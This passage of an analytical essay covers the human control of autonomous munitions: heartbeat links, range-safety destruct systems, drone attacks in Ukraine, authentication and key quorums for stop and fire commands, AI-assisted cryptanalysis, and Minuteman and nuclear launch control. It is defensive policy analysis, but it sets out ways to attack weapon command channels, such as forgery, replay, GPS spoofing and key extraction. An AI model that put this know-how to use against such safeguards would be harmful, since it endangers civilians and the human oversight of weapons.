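and it is lowest when *T* = 3 ln(180/*L*). If hitting the family car is as bad as losing 20 attacks, the best interval is 6.6 seconds. If it is as bad as losing 100, the best interval is 1.8 seconds, and from 180 upwards it is zero, which means that the munition should never attack without an unbroken link. The formula slightly overstates the number of lost attacks, because an interruption near the end of a dive changes nothing. But any choice of *T* implies some value of *L*, so the commander should set the interval and the programmer should not.

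The heartbeat also has to depend on a person. If the console sends it automatically, the attack stays authorised even after the operator has collapsed. Train drivers have long held down a "dead man's handle" that applies the brakes when they let go, and the operator could hold a trigger in the same way. The console should also stop sending heartbeats if the video freezes, since an operator who can't see the truck has no basis for renewing the permission.

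The safety officer's separate network needs its own heartbeat, or a stop sent over it could fail without anyone noticing. The second heartbeat makes the munition easier to jam because both links must now work. If each of two independent links works 95% of the time, both work only about 90% of the time. When contact returns, the munition should wait for new permission. Otherwise an enemy could restart the dive at a chosen moment by switching the jammer off. Heartbeats need the same protection against forgery as any other command.

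### Destroying a rocket that goes off course

Rocket ranges have decades of experience with a stop that must work when everything else has failed. Traditionally, a safety officer on the ground follows the rocket by radar and sends a coded radio command to destroy it if it crosses a limit. The rocket's flight termination system, which has its own receivers and batteries, usually in duplicate, then sets off explosive charges that cut open the tanks or the casing. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, its two boosters flew on for 37 seconds until the safety officer destroyed them.

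Range officers may also have to destroy a rocket when they lose track of it, as happened on the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron in May 2017. The rocket was flying normally, but safety officials stopped receiving its position because a contractor had misconfigured the ground software. An armed force that makes its weapons self-destruct when the link fails should expect to lose some this way even without enemy interference.

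Since February 2017 SpaceX has flown its Falcon 9 with a destruct system that needs no command from the ground, and other companies have adopted similar ones. Before launch, engineers load limits on the rocket's position and speed into an onboard computer, which fires the charges itself if the rocket breaks one. This removes the radio link as a point of failure and saves the seconds a human would take to react. But firing the charges doesn't always destroy the rocket quickly. When SpaceX's first full Starship tumbled out of control in April 2023, it took about 40 seconds to break up after the onboard system fired its charges.

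The imaginary munition's safety monitor could likewise end the mission at the edge of the search area, with or without a link. Like Auto GCAS, range safety is a precedent only for automatic limits on things a computer can measure. At worst, a range safety error usually destroys only a rocket, because rockets fly mostly over empty sea. But a munition over a town may do less damage by flying on to a field than by exploding where it is.

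### Drones in Ukraine that attack without a link

Jamming is so common in Ukraine that both armies have looked for ways to avoid relying on radio. Many drones now trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't affect, so the pilot stays in control until impact. Others have software that can finish the attack alone, though the evidence on these varies a good deal.

The best-documented attack by a drone with no control link took place in July 2026, when a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026) summarises an investigation by *The New York Times*, which relied on Ukrainian investigators and experts who had examined the wreckage. The drone had a commercial Nvidia AI chip and no parts for remote piloting. Its operators had programmed it to fly to the area, and the software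 reportedly picked the object to hit. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, adds that the operators had told it to attack propane tanks, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people sheltering.

The missing radio parts are strong evidence that nobody could have called the drone back. The software's choice of target is less certain, because the experts inferred it from the wreckage. Ukraine also has an interest in how the world sees the attack, but that doesn't explain why the radio parts were missing.

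A claim about an earlier attack depends mainly on Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who described a 2024 test near Bakhmut in which ten drones found their own targets and killed at least two soldiers. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area, he said. Castellanos-Jankiewicz treats the soldiers as probably the first people killed by fully autonomous drones. The account is plausible because the technology existed, but Kokhanovskyy sells drones and there is little public evidence.

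People often read too much into two better-known examples. Ukrainian intelligence has described the V2U, a Russian munition that appeared in February 2025, as able to find and attack targets without an operator. This is one side's assessment of an enemy weapon's capabilities, and it doesn't establish that a particular V2U chose the target it hit. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukrainian drones attacked airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators selected the final targets on their screens, and the software could adjust a drone's path and complete the attack if the signal failed. Spiderweb is therefore mostly an example of drones that default to completing an attack on a target an operator has approved.

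### Is judgment before launch enough?

Horowitz thinks human judgment before launch can be enough. For the future air-to-air missile that nobody can overrule, the commander who authorises force and the operator who launches the missile exercise that judgment. Horowitz sees little difference between this missile and today's radar-guided AIM-120, except that the new seeker is smarter. He would accept the same arrangement for a drone aircraft whose commander has authorised it to attack enemy bombers. He adds that the United States may have to fight in the Pacific without reliable communications, where a weapon that needs a link might be useless. He accepts that such weapons suit "cleaner" battlefields, and that an autonomous tank would need much closer supervision.

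The Red Cross insists on supervision and the ability to intervene, and would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently predict. Human Rights Watch would ban weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control. The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini would require a high level of human control by default, with exceptions only for particular weapons and uses that states have agreed on. They argue mainly that a program that identifies targets better than soldiers do on average may still make mistakes that no soldier would. For example, researchers have altered a picture of a school bus so that a program labelled it an ostrich. A human in a position to intervene might catch such an error.

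Supporters of supervision also worry about who can be blamed. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that once a drone is jammed, only what people did before launch counts, and that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. A commander whose drone unforeseeably kills civilians while nobody is watching will probably not face trial. Miller's view that commanders can be responsible for weapons they don't directly control works well when the danger was obvious beforehand, but badly when nobody had reason to expect what the weapon did.

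Flight time greatly affects both positions. Suppose that something the commander didn't foresee, such as a family car or an ambulance, enters the search area once every two hours on average. The chance of at least one such arrival within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*t*/2). That chance is 0.8% for a weapon that flies for one minute and 99% for one that searches for nine hours, as a newer version of the Harpy can.

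Horowitz has the better argument about the one-minute weapon. A link would matter in fewer than one flight in a hundred, and even then the operator might not notice the car in time. Requiring one would also outlaw missiles that armed forces have used for decades. Without a link, the outcome depends on judgment before launch, which was poor aboard the *Gettysburg*.

The comparison with older missiles fails for the nine-hour weapon, because nobody can judge in the morning what will be on a road in the afternoon. Amoroso and Tamburrini's default makes sense here, although their way of granting exceptions could be slow, because a few states could block agreement on a weapon that most consider harmless.

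The risk also depends on how often unforeseen arrivals happen. If the nine-hour weapon attacks only bombers, in airspace closed to airliners, there might be one such arrival in 1,000 hours. The chance of one during the flight is then 0.9%, about the same as for a one-minute flight over the road. Horowitz's example of the drone aircraft is therefore more defensible than one would expect from its long flight, provided that the software can reliably recognise a bomber.

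A commander could use the same calculation to decide how long a weapon may search without contact. If the highest acceptable chance of an unforeseen arrival is 5%, the munition over the road may search for about six minutes after its last heartbeat, and must then turn back or disarm. The weapon against bombers may search for about 51 hours, longer than its fuel would last. An enemy who can jam the road for six minutes will defeat every munition sent there. Some commanders will find that intolerable, but lengthening the limit would only transfer the risk to the people on the road. Commanders can instead send the munition to a place with less traffic or use a drone on a cable.

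## Securing override commands against forgery, capture and misuse

An enemy who can forge commands can direct a weapon, whereas jamming only blocks commands. The harm depends mostly on whose commands the enemy can forge. Suppose each operator supervises ten munitions, each commander has five operators, and headquarters has 30 commanders. An enemy with one operator's key can command ten munitions, but with the headquarters key they can command all 1,500.

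Hackers took over a top-level control channel on 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine. They broke into the network that the American company Viasat used to manage its customers' satellite modems, and sent commands that overwrote part of the modems' memory. The modems accepted the commands because they came through the legitimate channel in the correct format. Tens of thousands of modems across Europe went offline. The United States, Britain and the European Union later blamed Russia for the attack.

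The top channel should therefore have as little authority as possible. Headquarters may need to stop every munition at once, for example when a ceasefire begins. It does not need to order 1,500 attacks with one message, so each permission to attack can cover a single mission.

### Who might attack the command channels

An adversary may want to trigger an attack that no authorized person ordered, or to halt a legitimate attack with a false stop command. Preventing a genuine stop command from taking effect can be just as useful to them.

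| Attacker | Starting advantage | Likely aim | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy | Radio equipment, and perhaps a captured weapon or console | A false stop across the force, or a false attack on friendly troops or civilians | Authentication, and keys that work on few weapons |
| Insider | A genuine key | Any of the three, or money for the key | A quorum for firing, and logs |
| Supplier | Control of software updates | A false stop, to prevent a use it objects to | Updates that need the armed force's approval |
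| Usurping commander | Genuine authority and genuine keys | A false attack on rivals, and blocked stops from everyone else | A quorum, and stops that the commander cannot clear |

An enemy that can forge commands may gain more by ordering a weapon to attack an ally's civilians than by ordering it to stop, since the attack might lead the ally to close its bases to US forces. In a June 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Gallego (2026) asked how regularly the Pentagon briefs allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. An ally that knows about the weapons is probably less likely to mistake an attack ordered by a forged command for American policy.

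Suppliers can accidentally do harm, for example through a routine update. Wei and Shu recommend that armed forces keep the right to stay on a tested version and to go back to it after an update.

A usurping commander is the hardest attacker to stop because every command they send is genuine, and better cryptography would only make those commands more reliable.

### What authentication can prove

Authentication lets the munition check that a command came from someone with the right key and was not altered in transit. Encryption hides the command's contents. For a stop command, authentication matters much more than secrecy, since the enemy will see the munition pull up anyway.

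Two methods are commonly used to verify that a command is genuine. With a shared key, the control station and the munition hold the same secret number. The station uses the key to calculate a short tag from the command, and the munition repeats the calculation and checks that the tags match. With a digital signature, the station signs the command with a private key that never leaves the station, and the munition checks the signature with a matching public key.

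The difference between shared and public keys matters most after an enemy captures a munition. An enemy who extracts a shared key from a crashed munition can forge commands to every other munition that uses the same key. A public key can only check signatures, so extracting one does not let the enemy forge commands. A force that uses shared keys should therefore give each munition a different key.

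Authentication alone doesn't prevent replay, in which an enemy records a genuine command and transmits it again later. Yesterday's permission to attack a truck at the bridge would still carry a valid tag today. Each command therefore needs a number that the munition accepts only once, and the munition has to store the last number so that it survives a loss of power. An enemy may also delay a command that the munition hasn't yet received, so permissions need an expiry time too. Heartbeats need both protections, because a replayed heartbeat could keep an attack authorised after the operator releases the trigger.

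Replies need authentication too. If an enemy jams a stop command and sends the operator a forged message that the munition has obeyed it, the operator will probably not resend the command.

A valid command still proves only which key produced it. The person at the console may be an enemy soldier who has captured it, an operator who is being forced to send the command, or an operator who misunderstands the situation.

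### Links left unprotected

In December 2009 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that militants in Iraq had used software costing as little as $26 to record live video from American Predator drones, which transmitted it without encryption. American officials had known about the weakness since the war in Bosnia in the 1990s, but had assumed that local enemies would not know how to exploit it. The officials found no evidence that the militants had taken control of a drone.

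The militants' access was still useful, because people who can see what a drone is watching know when to move. An unprotected video link may also let an enemy replace the video. If the operator of the imaginary munition is shown a recording of an empty road, they won't see the family car and won't order a stop.

An attacker can also deceive the weapon's navigation without interfering with the command link. In June 2012 Todd Humphreys and a team from the University of Texas at Austin demonstrated this on a small helicopter drone in New Mexico, with the owner's cooperation. They transmitted false satellite navigation signals from several hundred metres away. The signals indicated that the hovering drone was climbing, so its computer made it descend sharply, and a safety pilot had to take manual control.

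The drone used civilian signals, which had no authentication, while military receivers can use encrypted ones. The test is therefore weak evidence about military drones, and does not confirm Iran's account of how it captured the American stealth drone. But it shows that protecting the command channel isn't enough. If a munition's search area depends on satellite navigation, an enemy who can falsify the munition's position reading can move the area without forging a command.

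### Separate keys for stopping and firing

Stop commands should be authenticated with a different key from commands that permit an attack. Many people need the right to stop the munition, so many devices will hold stop keys, and the enemy will probably capture one eventually. If the same key could also authorize firing, giving it to each additional safety officer would make a false attack more likely. Under control by veto, a key that can restart an attack by clearing a stop needs the same protection as a firing key.

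If the enemy captures a console that has its own key, the force also has to cancel that key. It can send its munitions a message to reject the key, but the message may not reach a munition that is already flying or out of contact. Keys that expire with the mission, for instance after two hours, limit the damage without any message. But a unit that the enemy has cut off from its headquarters for a week will run out of valid keys, just when it may need its weapons most. The unit could carry sealed reserve keys, but it would have to guard those too.

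The munition could accept a permission only under the current key, but accept a stop under either the current key or the previous one. A safety officer who missed the last key change could then still save the family in the car. But a stolen stop key would remain useful for longer, so the force should be able to cancel the old key early if it knows about a theft.

Tamper-resistant chips protect keys inside a captured weapon by erasing them when someone opens the case. This delays the enemy, but a laboratory with several captured munitions and no deadline may eventually extract the keys. A rough landing could also erase the keys of a weapon that its own side has recovered. Designers should assume that the enemy will eventually extract any key stored in a munition, and make sure that each key works on only one munition.

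Changing keys doesn't protect captured cipher machines if an insider sells the new keys. In January 1968 North Korea captured the American intelligence ship *Pueblo* with several cipher machines aboard. The machines should have been of limited use without the current keys, which the US Navy changed regularly. But John Walker, a Navy communications specialist, had begun selling keys to the Soviet Union a few months earlier, and he and his accomplices continued until 1985.

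Logs can help catch an insider like Walker if they record who used each key and when. They should include the commands a weapon rejected, because a run of failed attempts may be the first sign of an attack. Each entry can include a digest of the previous one (a short number calculated from its contents), so that anyone who changes an old entry must also change all the later ones to hide it. The munition's own copy is usually destroyed with it, so the munition should transmit entries in flight. Someone independent must also hold a copy. Wei and Shu warn of "audit asymmetry", in which the supplier can see how its software behaved but the armed force can't. A usurping commander with the only copy would have a similar advantage over investigators.

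### How many key holders should agree

A quorum protects against a single dishonest or captured key holder. Suppose five people hold keys. During a campaign, each has a 1% chance of being compromised, meaning that an enemy controls the person or the key. At any moment, each also has a 20% chance of being unreachable. If these events are independent, the chance that at least *k* of *n* holders are compromised is

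P(at least *k*) = Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

Here *p* is 0.01, and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people from *n*. For two of five, it is easier to subtract the chances of none and exactly one from 1:

1 − 0.99⁵ − 5 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.001

The same formula gives the chance of reaching enough holders, with *p* equal to 0.8.

| Holders who must agree | Chance that enough are compromised | Chance of reaching enough |
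|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 99.97% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 99.3% |
| 3 | 0.001% | 94.2% |
| 4 | 1 in 20 million | 73.7% |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 32.8% |

If any two holders can fire, an enemy has about a 0.1% chance of gaining the power to fire, and two loyal holders are nearly always available. Requiring a third holder makes a false attack about 100 times less likely, but leaves the force unable to fire nearly 6% of the time. That failure rate may be acceptable for a munition that targets trucks, but probably not for an air defence battery.

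If any one person can order a stop, the chance of a hostile stop is about 4.9%. Requiring two people for a stop as well would reduce this to 0.1%, but it would raise the chance of reaching too few people to order a genuine stop from 0.03% to 0.7%. The larger problem is that two people don't have time to confer during a ten-second dive.

It makes sense to require more people to authorize a stop that affects more weapons. One person should be able to stop a single attack, since an enemy who triggered that stop would gain little. Stopping the entire force should require two people, because that ability would be so valuable to an enemy, who would probably save it for the first hour of an invasion. When a ceasefire calls for such a stop, there is usually time to find a second key holder.

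### When key holders fail together

These figures are far too low if one event can compromise several holders at once. For example, all five might use the same model of key device, with the same flaw. Suppose each holder's total risk is still 1%, but a tenth of it comes from a shared flaw that exposes all five keys. The chance that at least two holders are compromised rises from 0.1% to about 0.18%. The chance that at least three are compromised rises about 100-fold, from 0.001% to 0.1%. Requiring all five to agree would hardly reduce the risk further, because the shared flaw alone has a 0.1% chance of exposing every key.

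People can be linked in the same way as devices, so a quorum whose members recruited one another provides little protection. Walker recruited a friend, his brother and his son, all of whom were serving or had served in the Navy.

Holders also tend to lose contact at the same time. If all five rely on one satellite that is out of service 5% of the time, nobody can order a stop at least 5% of the time, compared with 0.03% if their links failed independently. Adding a sixth holder on the same satellite wouldn't lower that 5%.

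Armed forces can reduce these links by giving key holders different devices and networks, and by having different authorities appoint them. This costs money and adds equipment to check. It also raises the chance that at least one device has a flaw, which matters where a single key is enough to stop a weapon. Separate designs are therefore more valuable for firing keys than for stop keys.

### Cryptography for weapons that last decades

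All of these protections depend on mathematical problems that an enemy can't solve in time, but a weapon may still be in service when those problems become solvable. The US Army fielded its first Patriot batteries in the 1980s and still uses the system. RSA, a common method for digital signatures, dates from the late 1970s. An RSA public key contains a large number that is the product of two secret primes. The primes are easy to find for a small number such as 3,233, which is 53 times 61, but the numbers in real keys have hundreds of digits.

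AI made the older, shorter keys noticeably weaker in 2026. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher used the company's model and idle graphics processors to factor an 896-bit number, the second such record in 16 days. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) puts the effort at ten days and about 30 years of processor time, which implies roughly 1,100 processors working at once, a number many governments could afford.

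*Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November, AI agents working with cryptographers found cheaper ways to forge signatures made with 1024-bit keys and to factor the keys. Keys of 2048 bits and more remain secure. American standards had already ruled out new 1024-bit signatures after 2013, but a weapon designed before then could still have such a key built into the chip that checks its software. An enemy who forged that signature could replace the software, including the part that obeys stop commands.

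Newer methods have problems too. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected cryptographic methods or publish their own research methods. They described no immediate threat to the public, and the findings don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist future quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that three US agencies also saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

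An armed force can't wait for the details, because it may be unable to update its weapons later. The NSA (2026), the US agency that protects classified and military networks, warned on 2 December that signature checks built into hardware may be "difficult or impossible to update after acquisition". It told operators to plan to replace hardware where necessary, and to buy systems with enough spare memory and processing power for future methods. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January 2027.

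The post-quantum replacements may also need to be replaced. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a newer post-quantum signature method that no production system relied on. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a company statement of 30 November about ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the standards that governments are adopting. According to the statement, a new quantum algorithm solves some of the underlying problems faster, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. The company still considers the two standards among the strongest available, but has less long-term confidence in the type of mathematics behind them.

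Designers can guard against one signature method being broken by having each command signed with two unrelated methods. The munition would accept permission to attack only if both signatures were valid, but would accept a stop command if either was valid. An enemy who broke one method could then forge stop commands but not permission to attack.

Post-quantum signatures are also long, which can delay a stop. At the strength the NSA requires, an ML-DSA signature is 4,627 bytes, or about 37,000 bits. A slow tactical radio at 9,600 bits a second would need almost four seconds to send it. The time budget for the 20-second dive left only one second to spare, so the stop would come about three seconds too late. A 16-byte shared-key tag takes about a hundredth of a second to send, and its security doesn't depend on factoring. The ground crew can therefore use the long signatures before launch to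 load a fresh shared key into the munition, and the operator can use short tags in flight.

Making a munition's cryptography replaceable creates another channel with top-level authority, because whoever can install a new method on every munition can also install one that accepts the wrong person's commands. Updates should require approval from a quorum, and the munition should accept them only on the ground, through a cable.

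### Whether to install a remote stop at all

A weapon with no remote stop would avoid some of these risks. A receiver for stop commands gives the enemy something to attack, and a successful forgery could disarm a force in the first hour of a war. American nuclear missiles have no command that destroys them after launch, and a common explanation is that an enemy might learn to send it.

Much depends on how many munitions a single stop command can halt, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a force launches 1,000 munitions in a campaign, 50 of them at the wrong target, and remote stops prevent 25 of those mistaken attacks. Suppose also that each of five key holders has an independent 1% chance of having their key captured or misused during the campaign. If any one key can stop the entire force, there is a 4.9% chance of losing all 950 sound attacks, or about 47 on average. If the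 stop needs two keys, the chance falls to 0.1% and the average loss to about one. These averages understate the danger, because losing 950 attacks at once could lose the war, but even then a 0.1% risk may be worth taking to avoid 25 mistaken attacks.

The objection is weaker for weapons under control by consent, which need permission by radio before they attack. An enemy can already prevent their attacks by jamming the link. A forged stop has a similar effect, but it can reach weapons far beyond a jammer's range. Keeping single-target stops on local links, and allowing only the two-person stop on the wider network, removes much of that advantage.

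The case against a remote stop is stronger for a weapon that would otherwise need no receiver. A missile that flies for one minute would gain little from a remote stop. A ship's Phalanx gun needs a stop, but the crew can use a switch that is wired directly to the gun and that nobody outside the ship can reach. A munition that searches a road for hours should have a remote stop despite the risk of forgery, because otherwise nobody could call off an attack on a family who drove into the area after launch.

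## Nuclear launch control as a worked example of nested authority

Nuclear forces have spent decades guarding against forged orders, disloyal officers and broken communication links, because one mistake could kill millions. The US Air Force has run its Minuteman missiles since the early 1960s under rules that combine permissions, stops, a quorum, coded keys and a backup channel. It publishes enough of those rules to show how they work together.

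The missiles stand in underground silos at least three miles apart, so that one incoming warhead can't destroy several. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Simple Method for Taking U.S. Land-Based Nuclear Missiles Off High Alert* (2015), the launch crew works in a buried control centre several miles from the silos. Each centre has two officers and normally controls ten missiles. Five centres make up a squadron with 50 missiles.

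### From the president's order to a launch

The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the procedure at a control centre that is now a museum. Wiese, in *The myth of the big red button*, describes the present one, which is similar:

1. A coded order from the president reaches the crew, and both officers check that it is genuine.
2. The crew enables the missiles with a code. One officer compares this to cocking a pistol.
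3. The officers turn a key and three switches at the same moment. In the older centre they turned two keys, 12 feet apart, so that one person couldn't turn both.
4. The turn sends a "launch vote", which can go to any missile in the squadron.
5. The missiles launch when a second vote arrives from another centre or from an aircraft.

The crew also needs a launch code from outside, as the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* explains. Each rule deals with a different danger.

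| Rule | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| The launch code comes from outside | Crews that decide to start a war on their own |
| Two officers must act together | One officer who is disloyal, disturbed or mistaken |
| Two centres must vote | A crew that conspires, or intruders who capture a centre |
| Another centre can inhibit a launch | A false vote |
| Several centres can override an inhibit | A crew that blocks a genuine order |
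| An aircraft can launch the missiles | An attack that destroys the centres |

The second officer is useful only when alert enough to notice what the first is doing. One of the two may sleep on duty, but both must be awake if the centre's blast door is open. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny* reported that in 2013 the Air Force punished crews at two bases for leaving the door open while one officer slept. Tiredness and routine will put the same pressure on any rule that requires two people to approve a drone attack.

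### Stopping a launch and overruling the stop

The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) require a crew to begin sending inhibit (stop) commands immediately if it sees signs of an unauthorised command to enable or launch a missile. In normal operation, at least two launch control centres must be able to monitor and inhibit every silo.

The rules also set a "one-vote timer" to at least 30 minutes, so that other centres have time to notice and inhibit a single launch command. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems* (1996) required at least six hours for one type of equipment. Such a timer makes sense only if a lone vote takes effect when the time runs out. One crew can therefore probably launch by itself if no other crew is able to object, although an officer whom Wiese quotes says that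 it can't. Two centres launch by consent, but a single vote seems to need only the absence of a veto, presumably so that one centre could still carry out the president's order after an attack had destroyed the other four.

If the other centres broke down in peacetime, a false vote from the last working centre would be dangerous because nobody could veto it. Under the rules, that centre therefore loses its launch codes and keeps only the inhibit code. If tension rises, the Air Force can restore the launch codes, but two complete crews must then be on duty in the centre and both must authenticate the order, which recreates the two-crew quorum in one room.

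Several centres together can override one that tries to inhibit an authorised launch. The precedence rule for the imaginary munition is stricter, because only the person who ordered a stop, a deputy or a superior may clear it. The Air Force has good reason to allow the override, since one disloyal crew could otherwise block many missiles during a nuclear attack, when no superior might be alive to clear the stop. But the override also lets conspirators defeat a justified stop. A munition that hunts trucks should keep the stricter rule, because a lost attack on a truck seldom matters enough to justify that risk.

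Each silo also has a switch that no launch centre can override. A maintenance team turns it with a key to disconnect the missile from outside launch signals, and the missile stays disconnected until someone returns to the silo and turns the switch back. When the first President Bush took 450 older Minuteman missiles off alert in 1991, crews disconnected them all within two days. The Union of Concerned Scientists wants the Air Force to disconnect all its current missiles in the same way, to prevent a launch in response to a false alarm. Reconnecting 450 missiles would take under 12 hours by one estimate, far too long if an attack is already on its way.

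### The aircraft as a backup channel

An aircraft that can launch missiles by radio allows a launch even if every control centre is lost, but it also gives an intruder another way to gain access. The control centres therefore block the aircraft's access until emergency procedures allow it. If no centre can block that access, a team must switch the missile off by hand.

Crews must also keep a "hold-off timer" for the aircraft from reaching zero without authorisation. The timer appears to work like the heartbeat that maintains a munition's permission to attack, except that losing contact with the centres makes the missiles start accepting commands from the aircraft. The aircraft's crew still needs a valid order to launch them.

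### Fifty missiles out of contact

On 23 October 2010, the control centres of one squadron at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost normal communication with all 50 of their missiles for about 45 minutes. The centres take turns checking each missile's status. One centre "didn't wait to take its turn", according to an Air Force spokesman quoted in *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010), and its messages collided with those from the other centres.

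According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the crews switched control of all 50 missiles to one centre, soon brought most of the other centres back online, and kept one offline for examination. Security forces checked every silo, which took several hours. The Air Force found no sign of sabotage.

Officials said the force never lost its ability to launch, because the aircraft and other backups still worked. John Noonan, a former launch officer quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, replied that the Air Force had lost control of 50 missiles because of "one little circuit board". In about 300 shifts, he had seen a single missile lose contact three or four times.

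The official claim is plausible for launching missiles, but it is less certain that the crews could have prevented a launch. If they couldn't rely on the status reports, they might not have noticed a false launch command. The safety rules normally require a team to switch off any missile that nobody can monitor. A team needs about an hour to prepare and travel, so the fault ended before anyone could have reached most of the silos.

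The five centres were also less independent than the voting rules suggest, because they shared a network that one faulty centre could block. Similar faults had occurred at two other bases in the late 1990s. The crews recovered by isolating the faulty centre, and a network of drone stations needs the same ability.

### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders it to, and never explode otherwise. Insiders call this the "always/never rule". These requirements conflict because every lock that makes an unauthorised explosion less likely also adds something that can fail after a genuine order.

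The conflict became acute when the United States stationed nuclear weapons with its allies in Europe. Members of Congress who toured the bases in 1960 found American bombs on allied aircraft, sometimes with a single American sentry to prevent an unauthorised take-off. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe. They prevent anyone from arming or launching a weapon without the right code. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had objected that no single device could increase both safety and readiness.

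Other devices in the warhead guard against accidents. The Department of Defense requires the chance of a premature nuclear explosion to be at most one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in an accident such as a plane crash. A switch called a stronglink lets power through only when it receives a pattern of electrical pulses that lightning or a short circuit is very unlikely to imitate. A second stronglink does so only when sensors detect the expected flight path. In a fire or impact, another part that the warhead needs to detonate is designed to fail before the stronglinks do.

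A human must enter the first stronglink's pattern, because the weapon is not allowed to store it. Likewise, the imaginary munition should not store a valid permission to attack, because a software fault might cause the munition to use it.

Crews may also defeat a lock to stay ready to launch. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said in 2004 that the Air Force had for years set the missiles' unlock codes to eight zeros to avoid delaying a launch. The Air Force later told Congress that it had never used such a code. Whichever account is correct, a commander who fears losing a battle because someone forgot a code has a reason to choose an easy one.

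### One person at the top

The president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, but almost every important step below the president needs two people. According to the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the president doesn't need the agreement of Congress or military leaders, and neither can overrule the order. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but CRS expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation more often than to refusal. The codes the president carries prove who is giving the order, but nothing in the procedure tests whether the order is wise.

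This arrangement began as a safeguard, with President Truman keeping the decision for himself to limit the power of his generals, according to Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*. A 1948 policy paper, NSC-30, made it official, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*. During the Cold War, speed became another argument for it. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine perhaps half that. After detection, checking and briefing, the president might have less than ten minutes to decide.

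Speed is a good argument for letting one person order retaliation, but it doesn't apply to a US first strike, when no attack is under way. In 2018 Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed that the defence secretary certify that a first-strike order is valid and the attorney general certify that it is legal. The president appoints both and can dismiss both, so this requirement would be a weak check on a determined president, but it could prevent a strike ordered in anger or confusion. Dumbacher considers limits on a first strike possible but sees little support in Congress for the current bills.

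An override hierarchy for drones that restrains only the operators has the same gap, which plotters could use in a coup.

### When the leaders are dead

Gower (2019), a former submarine commander who later oversaw nuclear policy at the defence ministry, explains in *United Kingdom* that only the prime minister can order a British nuclear launch, although he or she may name deputies in a crisis. An enemy might try to prevent retaliation by killing these few people. To guard against this, each new prime minister writes a letter to the commander of each of the four missile submarines. A commander may open the letter only after a long series of checks indicates that an attack has devastated Britain.

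Forces News lists four instructions that people believe the prime minister's letters to nuclear submarine captains may contain: retaliate, don't retaliate, use your own judgment, or join the American or Australian forces. When Britain changed prime ministers in 2026, the defence ministry said it held no record of the options (Pashby, *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*).

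Britain's letters of last resort would be useless if a submarine needed a code from a destroyed headquarters, so Britain does not use permissive action links, and each submarine carries everything it needs to launch. Britain has thus favoured "always" over "never", and relies on its crews and procedures to prevent an unauthorised launch.

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". According to Blair (1993), the general staff would activate it in a crisis by sending a radio station part of the codes that unlocked the missiles. If sensors then detected both a loss of contact with the general staff and nuclear explosions nearby, the system would form a launch order. A small team had to carry out certain mechanical steps, and the rest was automatic.

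West Hawaii Today (2012) gives the humans a larger part, reporting in an article on Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, that a handful of duty officers in a deep bunker might have had to decide whether to retaliate. If those officers were free to refuse, they were a last human check rather than something closer to a component carrying out a procedure. Yarynich knew the system from the inside, which favours the article's account, but outsiders can't tell what the officers would have done.

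The letters and Perimeter are lost-link defaults with enormous consequences. Neither treats silence alone as a reason to fire, so jamming by itself should not set off a launch. The letters leave a human commander to interpret the silence, and the commander can take hours to check it. Perimeter relied more on sensors, and RAND lists a false indication from it as one of three ways a nuclear war could start inadvertently. Yarynich thought it foolish to keep Perimeter secret, since it could deter only an enemy who knew about it.

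### The 2024 statement on human control

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and agreed that humans must keep control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Chinese account, printed beside the American one in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*, contains nearly the same words. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before.

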